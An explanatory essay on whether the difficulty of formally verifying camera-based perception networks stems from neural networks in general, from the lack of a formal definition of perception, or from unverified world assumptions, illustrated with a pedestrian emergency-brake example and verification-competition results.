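# Is the difficulty of proving compliance for vision systems a general problem of verifying neural networks?

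## What it means to prove that a neural network meets a requirement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves correctly on every input covered by a stated condition. Computer scientists developed it for hand-written software and for circuits, and since at least 2010 they have tried to extend it to neural networks, which now do much of the object recognition in camera images. Image recognition has been a hard case. Engineers can rarely prove that a network on a car meets even a requirement as simple as "detect every pedestrian", and specialists disagree about why. The cause may be neural networks in general, perception, or the difficulty of using a proof about a program to establish what will happen on a street.

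A neural network computes a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness values of an image (921,600 numbers for a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels), and the output might be one score for "pedestrian" and one for "no pedestrian". In between, the network applies layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the function as f_w, where w stands for the weights, the numbers used in the multiplications. Programmers do not choose the weights; a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match, as closely as possible on average, the correct answers that people have attached to a large set of example inputs. The weights are fixed once training stops. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the network is then as definite a mathematical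 object as any other program, although none of its code defines what a pedestrian is.

### Requirements, specifications and the world between them

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes "requirement" from "specification", which are near synonyms in everyday engineering talk. A requirement is a desired relationship among things in the environment. Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. A specification describes how the machine should behave at its interface with the environment, in enough detail to bring about the desired relationship.

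Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in a slot and pushes a rotating barrier to enter. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, but the controlling software can't detect entries. It can only detect coins and pushes, and lock or unlock the barrier. A specification may mention only events that the machine shares with its environment, may constrain only events that the machine controls, and may not depend on the future. The requirement that entries never exceed payments breaks these rules, so it cannot serve as a specification. They connect the requirement to a specification using facts about turnstiles that hold whatever the software does: a push comes before every entry, pushes and entries alternate, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, software that locks the barrier in time to keep pushes from exceeding coins also keeps entries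 from exceeding payments.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the scheme to machine learning and write it as

D, S ⊨ R

where D stands for the assumptions about the world (the domain), S for the specification and R for the requirement. In any world where D is true and the machine behaves as S describes, R is true as well. If two visitors can squeeze through on one push, D is false, and the zoo loses money although the software meets its specification perfectly.

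To show that a program f meets a requirement, then, somebody has to show that f meets S, that D and S together imply R, and that D is true. Formal verification in the strict sense does the first of these jobs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of S for a network, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs:

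for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that this holds without exception or to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Testing runs f on a sample of inputs, so it can refute S but doesn't show what f does on the inputs nobody tried. Validation checks that D is true of the real world and that S and R describe what people need. This takes observation and judgement, which a theorem cannot replace.

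The car industry uses some of these words differently. ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a simplified version of the standard's process, in which "verification" means testing the system on known hazardous scenarios and "validation" means looking for unknown ones. A manufacturer can therefore report that a system is verified without having proved anything mathematically.

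### An emergency brake, first with a distance sensor and then with a camera

Suppose a car must not hit a pedestrian standing in its lane. The car travels at no more than 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its brakes take effect within 0.2 seconds of a sensor reading and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. These figures are illustrative, but they are enough for a complete proof.

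Suppose first that a distance sensor reports r, the distance in metres to the nearest object in the lane, with an error of at most 1 metre. D consists of the figures above, plus the assumption that the pedestrian neither walks towards the car nor steps out less than 24 metres ahead of it. S is one line:

for all r ≤ 25, f(r) = brake

When the pedestrian is 24 metres away, the reading is at most 25, so the program has commanded the brakes by then. The car covers at most 3 metres during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while slowing down, or at most 21.75 metres in total, so it stops more than 2 metres short of the pedestrian. S would be the same whether the program f were a single hand-written comparison or a neural network with one input. The requirement is just as easy to formalise. Seshia and colleagues state a similar one in temporal logic, a notation for what holds over time: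 at every moment, if the vehicle is moving, its distance from objects in the environment exceeds a safety margin Δ.

However, a brake with only a distance sensor also stops for traffic cones, because a distance reading cannot distinguish a person from a cone. SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake that Borg and colleagues built in a driving simulator, has to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" matters for safety. The team rated needless braking as potentially fatal and impossible for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed. SMIRK therefore uses radar to find objects and a neural network on a camera image to decide which are pedestrians.

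So replace the distance sensor with a camera, and let x be an image. R has not changed, and neither have the assumptions about speed and brakes. The specification would now have to run something like this:

for all x that show a pedestrian in the lane within 25 metres, f(x) = brake

The phrase "show a pedestrian" causes the difficulty, because the program receives brightness values, and pedestrians are not among the things it shares with its environment. By Jackson and Zave's rules this line is still a requirement, just as "entries never exceed payments" was. At the zoo, an observable fact about barriers linked entries to pushes. The brake needs a set P of images to link pedestrians to pixels. D would have to contain "whenever a pedestrian stands within range, the camera produces an image in P", and S would become "for every x in P, f(x) = brake". P must include every picture the camera could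 take of any pedestrian in range, in any coat and any light, but it must exclude pictures of an empty road, or the car would brake when the road is clear. Seshia and colleagues call it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

Building the definition from parts does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) discusses a logical formula that says an image shows a pedestrian if it contains two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The formula is well-formed, but "leg" and "head" are no easier to define over an array of pixels than "pedestrian" is.

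Developers instead supply examples. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes training data as something like the detailed requirements of a learned component, since examples of inputs and outputs replace a written relation between them. Developers then replace the universal statement with numerical targets. In SMIRK, "identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios" became a list of targets for objects that the car would reach in under 4 seconds. These include an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres and a rate of missed pedestrians of no more than 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the network may also miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. Engineers can check these targets against labelled images, but a network that meets all of them may still fail on the next image, because the targets only concern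 rates on a set of images.

### The operational design domain

Engineers also narrow the claim by limiting it to an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as place, weather, light and speed, in which a system's makers intend it to work. SMIRK's domain covers country roads, with further restrictions. The practitioners Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* had difficulty specifying perception requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and operational design domains. They also had trouble detecting when a vehicle has left its domain.

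In the D, S ⊨ R scheme, an operational design domain is part of D. Bennaceur and colleagues use it to sort failures. They ran a braking system with a learned pedestrian detector through generated scenes in a simulator. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, who look small in the image, some where the pedestrian crossed from left to right, and some with bad weather. They count a failure inside the domain against the system, but read a failure in extreme fog as a sign that nobody had drawn the domain's boundary carefully enough. The developers can then change the system, the requirement or the domain. Narrowing the domain keeps the claim true by making it cover fewer conditions, which is legitimate as long as the car stays out of the fog. It doesn't solve the problem of the set P, because "fog", "dusk" and "country road" are words about the world too, and nobody has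 defined them over pixels.

### Local robustness

Most formal verification of image networks has therefore aimed at a property that does without any definition of a pedestrian. Fix one image x and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

Here class(x) is the category the network assigns to x, and ‖x′ − x‖ measures the distance between two images, often as the largest change in any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the formula covers every image made from x by brightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.01. There are infinitely many such images if pixel values are real numbers, so testing cannot check them all, but a proof can cover them.

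According to Cordeiro and colleagues, local robustness became popular partly because Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the answers of even the most accurate image networks. In a car, a faint pattern of noise could cause the network to miss a pedestrian. Local robustness is also easy to specify. Robustness to perturbations "naturally admits a precise mathematical formulation", according to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), while the high-level demands on a perception component do not. Local robustness fits the P-and-Q form exactly and needs only an example image, a distance and a number. Nobody has a precise definition of P, the set of images that a camera will meet in use, so specification writers commonly approximate it with small regions around the training images.

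Local robustness is a poor substitute. When a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step to the side in front of a pale wall, many pixels change by far more than a hundredth, so the new image lies outside the region around the old one and the proof does not cover it. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, object that the choice of region is arbitrary and that nobody can list in advance all the points around which the answer should stay constant. They doubt that such an analysis supports any clear safety claim. Local robustness also does not ensure that the answer is correct. If the network wrongly classifies x as an empty road, local robustness at x guarantees the same mistake on every image in the region around x. A specification writer can rule this out by requiring the correct label for x, but that label comes from a person who looked at that one picture, and it does not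 extend to pictures nobody looked at.

### Three obstacles and four views

The brake shows three separate ways in which a proof of compliance can fail.

There may be no formal statement to prove, as happened when the camera replaced the distance sensor. R was clear, but the set P that D and S both needed was missing.

Even if a requirement can be stated formally, the proof may be too hard to compute. Local robustness can be written in one line, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

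A correct proof can also rest on premises that are false of the world. Suppose that wet leaves reduce the braking of the car with the distance sensor from 6 to 4 metres per second squared. The car now needs about 31 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian, even though the specification was formal, the proof was easy and correct, and the program satisfied S.

People who think that neural networks are hard to verify whatever they process attribute the difficulty mostly to the amount of computation a proof takes. People who trace it to perception attribute it to the lack of a formal statement of the requirement, and would expect the same trouble with any program, learned or hand-written, that had to find pedestrians in pixels. People who hold that no proof about software can by itself establish what happens in the physical world locate the difficulty in the proof's premises, which somebody has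 to check by observation however good the mathematics is. People who think that engineers can prove compliance for the whole system try to avoid needing the missing statement by specifying the vehicle's behaviour instead of the network's, but much then depends on whether their assumptions about the network's errors are true.

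## First view: neural networks resist proof whatever they process

Verifiers run out of time on some small image networks even when checking local robustness, which has a one-line definition. The lack of a definition of a pedestrian therefore cannot fully explain why compliance is hard to prove. People who blame neural networks in general argue that a trained network has no readable design and that the search for a proof can grow exponentially with the number of units.

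Engineers can verify a hand-written braking program one function at a time, because a programmer wrote each function for a purpose. One function smooths the distance readings, and another calculates the stopping distance. Once a verifier has proved that the stopping-distance function never gives too low a figure, the rest of the proof can use that fact and ignore the code behind it. In a trained network, such as a pedestrian detector, nobody assigned the individual units a purpose. Researchers sometimes find a unit that responds mostly to wheels or to faces, but a proof can't rely on a tendency that has exceptions. The verifier has no proven facts about individual units to build on, so it has to reason about the whole network at once.

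### Two units and two cases

Most networks that verifiers handle use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear step. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without such steps, the whole network would be one linear function, which is easy to bound, but each ReLU can add a bend to that function.

Take a network with one input and two units,

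y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and try to prove that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so the claim is true. A verifier has only the weights to go on. The cheapest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible value through each step. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x). Their sum therefore lies in [0, 2]. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The sum could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at once, and interval arithmetic has thrown away the fact that both units read the same x.

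Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. If x ≥ 0, the left-hand unit outputs x and the other outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A unit is undecided if its input can be positive for some of the network inputs under consideration and negative for others. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n undecided units can require checking 2ⁿ cases. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each. If all 300 in a network were undecided, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Real searches are far smaller because many units are decided from the start and many combinations cannot occur, but they can still be long. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,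 2025) reports that the original attempts to verify ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

### Linear bound propagation with branch and bound

The best current verifiers avoid most of the cases by using better bounds. In linear bound propagation, the verifier encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the input z of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

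αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph. In the example above l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, with no splitting at all. The lines keep track of x, so the two x terms cancel, which the intervals could not do.

Such bounds describe a set that contains every output the network can produce, and perhaps others that it can't. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if everything in this larger set has the desired property, then so do the true outputs. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Linear bounds by themselves give a sound verifier but not a complete one, because a loose bound can leave a true property unproved.

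A slightly different network shows how. Let

t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. Its graph is a tent that stays at zero until x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and comes back down to zero at x = 1. Suppose the claim is that t never exceeds 0.5. Using the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for the unit that the formula subtracts, the verifier gets

t ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

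With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1. The best slope, α = 1/4, only lowers the bound to 0.75, so the verifier splits at x = 0. For negative x both units output zero and t = 0. For positive x, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and choosing α = 1/2 gives t ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof. The unit ReLU(x − 0.5) is still undecided in the positive half, but the verifier doesn't need to split it because the bound is already good enough.

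Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound does not prove the property, it chooses an undecided unit, splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It discards every part it has proved and continues with the rest. In the worst case it splits every unit, which leaves nothing to approximate, so for ReLU networks the method can be complete as well as sound. How long it takes depends on how early the bounds become tight. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, runs the procedure on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes automatically for each problem.

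### What NP-completeness implies

A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid the exponential search in every case. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single layer and very simple specifications. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed the same for networks that use only ReLU. It also closed a gap in an earlier proof by showing that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to write down and check. This needed proof because a counterexample consists of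 real numbers, which can have endless digits.

Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Another term for each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, which penalises inputs that are neither true nor false. The sum of all these terms stays above zero for every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast verifier for networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly. One benchmark in the competition consists of networks built this way, with up to 100 variables. Its designer knows the right answers in advance and can use them to look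 for bugs in the verifiers.

The result supports the view that images have little to do with the difficulty, since the construction involves no images and only a very simple network. The support is limited, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a network trained to recognise road signs need not resemble one built to encode a logic puzzle. Chip designers routinely solve very large satisfiability problems even though satisfiability is NP-complete. The result also does not set networks apart from other software. No algorithm can settle every such question for programs with loops and unlimited memory. By that measure, a ReLU network is easier to verify than software in general, because it always finishes after a fixed number of steps. However, trained networks lack the kind of structure that programmers give their code partly so that they can reason about it.

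A single bad input is also enough to refute a property, and anyone can check it by running the network, whereas a proof may need an enormous tree of cases. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness and keep soundness. They may return "unknown", and often will if the network is large enough.

### What verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

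The best measurements of what verifiers can do in practice come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost and allow at most six hours in total for each benchmark, a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the others form an extended track.

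In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances on the regular track, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances on the regular track, or about 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks, so the 2025 and 2026 totals are not directly comparable. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so a lack of expertise in writing verifiers may limit progress less than it used to.

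The 94% success rate depends heavily on who chose the instances and how. Almost a third of the 2026 regular track, 1,080 instances, comes from one benchmark on classifying sentences, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) and 30 inputs. Other benchmarks favor harder instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 categories, leaves out every image that a plain linear bound could already handle. All the designers also had to pick problems that somebody might solve within minutes. The rate therefore describes a negotiated set of problems and is a poor guide to how often verification would succeed on an arbitrary network.

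A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, better shows how much the search matters. It looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without branching. In 2026 it refuted 1,007 properties on the regular track, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 against the winner's 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran on machines without a graphics processor and has results for fewer benchmarks. Still, almost all of the gap is in the proofs, as we would expect from the theory.

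Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard the competition's networks are to verify. The largest, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, while the vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Both were on the extended track in 2025 and on the regular track in 2026. Verifying VGG16 is feasible because its 18 properties start with changes to a single pixel and work up to changes in all of them. If one pixel varies a little, nearly every unit keeps its sign and very few are undecided. If every pixel varies, the bounds widen from layer to layer and the number of undecided units can grow very large. A proof that lets one pixel vary in VGG16 may therefore take less work than a proof that lets every pixel vary in a network a thousand times smaller.

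### Transformers

A single split turns a ReLU into a straight line, so branch and bound suits it well. Transformers, the design behind language models and many recent image networks, also contain exponentials and multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Splitting tightens the straight-line bounds on these operations but never makes them exact.

Verifiers have had to settle for small, simplified networks and tiny image changes, as the competition's two vision transformers show. These have two or three layers and three attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The networks correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Verifiers try to prove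 local robustness when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers much larger networks but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. It applies geometric bounds to BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, it checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The calculated bounds sometimes failed to contain the true outputs, so the method enlarges them by a safety factor. A factor of 2 removed every failure in 450 test cases but lowered the share of certified cases at one perturbation size from 54% to 40%. Because the factor was chosen for producing no failures in these tests, there is experimental evidence that the enlarged bounds are sound, but not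 the guarantee that a sound verifier gives.

Small changes to internal numbers are also an odd thing to verify for a language model, whose real inputs are pieces of text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers claims about all texts up to a given length. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs must try a number of texts proportional to the number that exist. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or word pieces, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. This rules out the simplest approach, which is to run the model on every text, but the argument doesn't apply to verifiers that read the weights.

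### A proof about real numbers and a machine that rounds

Even when a verifier finishes and its proof is correct, the proof is normally about a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs millions or billions of additions, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and even how many images the machine handles at once.

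This caused a problem for the competition in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on the machine where the verifier had found them but satisfied it on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerant rule accepts more counterexamples and so contradicts more claimed proofs. It raised the number of wrong answers counted against CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, from 2 to 20.

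A judge who allows a tolerance could also accept contradictory answers, such as one tool's proof that an output never exceeds 1 and another tool's counterexample with an output of 0.9999999. In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and evaluated them all with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference software also rounds.

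Rounding can also hide deliberate sabotage. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed in 2020 that rounding errors had made two verifiers unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved more generally that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network over real numbers but unsound for the network as some machine runs it. They then built networks that behave well under one way of doing the arithmetic and badly under another. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for all of these networks, although the proofs could be valid for the ideal versions.

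Someone designed those networks to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. For an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly when two scores are almost tied. Szász and colleagues point out that bounds are sound for the deployed network if the machine always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same rounding. They suspect that covering every possible order would itself be NP-hard. A manufacturer who wants the guarantee would therefore have to fix the hardware and software in advance and repeat the proof after changing either. Other numerical programs need similar care, but few involve as many additions as a neural network or let their order depend so much on the machine.

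### Networks trained to be easy to verify

The most important reply to the pessimistic case is that engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, instead of considering verification only after training. In certified training, the training procedure computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around each example and adjusts the weights until even the worst output within the bounds is correct, or nearly so. This makes bounds that are quick to compute tight for the trained network. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer stays the same within the chosen region.

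This makes the search smaller but doesn't eliminate it. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with recent methods and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test properties. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or about 5%. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.33%, for a widened CIFAR-10 network with each colour value changing by up to 2/255, compared with 6.58% for the narrower version. The wider network classified more images correctly (85.37% against 83.54%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). If every unfinished case turned out to be provable, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% against 72.62%, so nobody knows which of the two is more robust. The properties were fully defined, so the unfinished cases show that computation alone can prevent a proof.

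Another approach avoids the search completely. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a network gives one number f(x), whose sign decides between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The sign cannot flip until the output has moved by |f(x)|, so the answer is certain to stay the same for every input within a distance of

|f(x)| / K

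of x. That takes one run of the network and one division. The difficulty is finding a good K. Multiplying together the constants of the layers always gives a valid one, but it is usually far too large. For the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the multiplication gives √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, whereas the true constant of the absolute value is 1. Over many layers such errors multiply, and the certified distance shrinks to almost nothing.

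Researchers avoid this problem by building layers that preserve lengths, so that each constant, and therefore the product, is exactly 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to networks with one and two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent a guarantee if the architecture is designed for it. They did have to give up some common parts, including attention, the central operation of a transformer, which has no simple Lipschitz bound. They replaced it with an operation that shifts some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this is a serious loss, because a Lipschitz limit prevents attention from switching sharply between parts of the input, and some tasks need it to.

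The table gives leading certified results from 2026. TinyImageNet has 200 categories of photographs and ImageNet has 1,000. "Each value" means every colour value may change by the stated amount. "Total" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | each value, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
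| CIFAR-10 | each value, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | each value, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | total, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | total, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | total, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | total, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

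These totals allow only tiny changes when spread over a whole image. A total of 36/255 lets a single colour value change by 36 of its 255 steps, but if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image of the size VGG16 takes, each value can change by less than a tenth of a step. Even a total of 1 allows only about two thirds of a step. People who think the difficulty lies in perception ask whether anyone on a road needs a guarantee about changes this small.

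Growth in size has also improved certified accuracy less than the jump to billions of parameters might suggest. The best earlier result that Hu and colleagues list for ImageNet at 36/255 is 40.7%, from a 2025 network called BRONet with 86 million parameters and extra computer-generated training images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without extra images but with over twenty times as many parameters. That is 3.6 points higher than BRONet trained without the extra images. At the larger distance of 1, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for an earlier, much smaller network to 22.4%, a larger improvement but from a low base.

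Randomised smoothing copes with a network of any size or design, because it never looks inside. Instead of using the network's answer on an image directly, the system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Slightly changing the original image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a clear majority cannot disappear at once. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, if the winning answer has a probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, it stays the winner within a distance of

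σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is about 0.64.

Smoothing requires no exponential search, so it is the strongest challenge to the claim that large networks are impossible to certify. However, the system has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, which users choose in advance. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and the original network may still be fragile. The network also has to run many times on each image, while an emergency braking system has only a fraction of a second to act. Adding more noise increases the certified distance but blurs the details that distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

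All of these methods lose some accuracy, and part of the loss seems to come from robustness itself rather than from the need for a proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that among CIFAR-10 networks tested only against known attacks, with no certificate, the best gets 74% of its answers right under attack. Its developers trained it on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They expect accuracy under attack to level off at around 90% and estimate that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. The survey also cites Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

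## Second view: perception lacks a requirement that can be written formally

A verifier that could prove or disprove any property of any network within a second would settle the 2,994 properties on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. But the makers of the pedestrian brake would still be unable to specify formally which images show a pedestrian. On the second view, the lack of this specification is the main obstacle to proving compliance.

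### Why nobody has written the definition

Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for recognising them. Without such rules, a verifier has no formal requirement to check the network against.

For tasks other than perception, a specification is often much shorter than any program that meets it. A sorting program may take many lines, but its specification is just that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Seshia and colleagues note that networks trained to sort have specifications much like those of traditional programs, although their weights are as unreadable as any other network's. Pedestrian detection has no such short specification. A formula that picked out exactly the images of pedestrians would itself be a perfect detector, and a manufacturer could install it in place of the network. Geng,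 Le and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, where they call writing a specification over the inputs "no easier than directly programming a solution".

This argument has a gap, because a formula can describe how an image is produced without providing a way to recognise what the image shows. For example, the formula could state that some arrangement of a person, a street and a camera would produce the image, which may well be simpler than a detector. However, writing this formally requires a model of how images are formed, and somebody then has to show that the model matches real cameras and streets.

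Several people who work on verification tools accept that a requirement for perception cannot be written formally. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, conclude that it is impossible to specify formally, without statistics, that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, say nearly the same about a simpler condition, "the road strongly bends to the right". Neither paper proves this. Both teams are judging from experience, and both use the claim to motivate their own method. Still, nobody has presented a working definition, and anyone who had one could easily show it.

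The problem remains even for objects that are defined more precisely than "pedestrian". Road authorities publish exact drawings of their traffic signs, with colours and dimensions, so there is little doubt about what a stop sign is. But no definition exists for the set of images a camera could take of a stop sign that is faded, tilted, half behind a branch or lit from behind. The verification competition has a benchmark on German road signs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each of its specifications uses one photograph, not the official drawing, and allows every pixel to change by at most 1 to 15 steps, depending on the property.

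### Regions around known images

A verifier checks a network over a specified set of inputs, and the simplest set is every possible array of pixels. Cheng and colleagues report that using this set always produces counterexamples, but these look nothing like what a camera could capture. Some have no texture at all, and experts reject them.

Another idea is to require robustness everywhere, so that any two images that are close together receive the same class. Seshia and colleagues define a version of this under the name global robustness. The requirement is too strong for a classifier if taken literally. A photograph of a pedestrian can be blended into a photograph of the same street when empty in 100 equal steps. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.01 at any step. A network that must keep its answer at every step therefore has to give the same answer for both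 photographs, and the same reasoning applies to any two images. Robustness makes sense only away from the boundary between the classes, and specifying that boundary would require a definition of a pedestrian.

That leaves small regions around images that people have already labelled. Geng and colleagues measured how much such regions cover on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits that includes 10,000 test images. The 2021 verification competition allowed changes of at most 0.05 per pixel on these images, and any two images of the same digit were much further apart than that. Even proving robustness around every training image would therefore have covered 0% of the test images, which stand in for future inputs. Enlarging the regions doesn't work either, because the team found an image within a distance of 0.2 of a training image of a 1 that the network classified as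 an 8.

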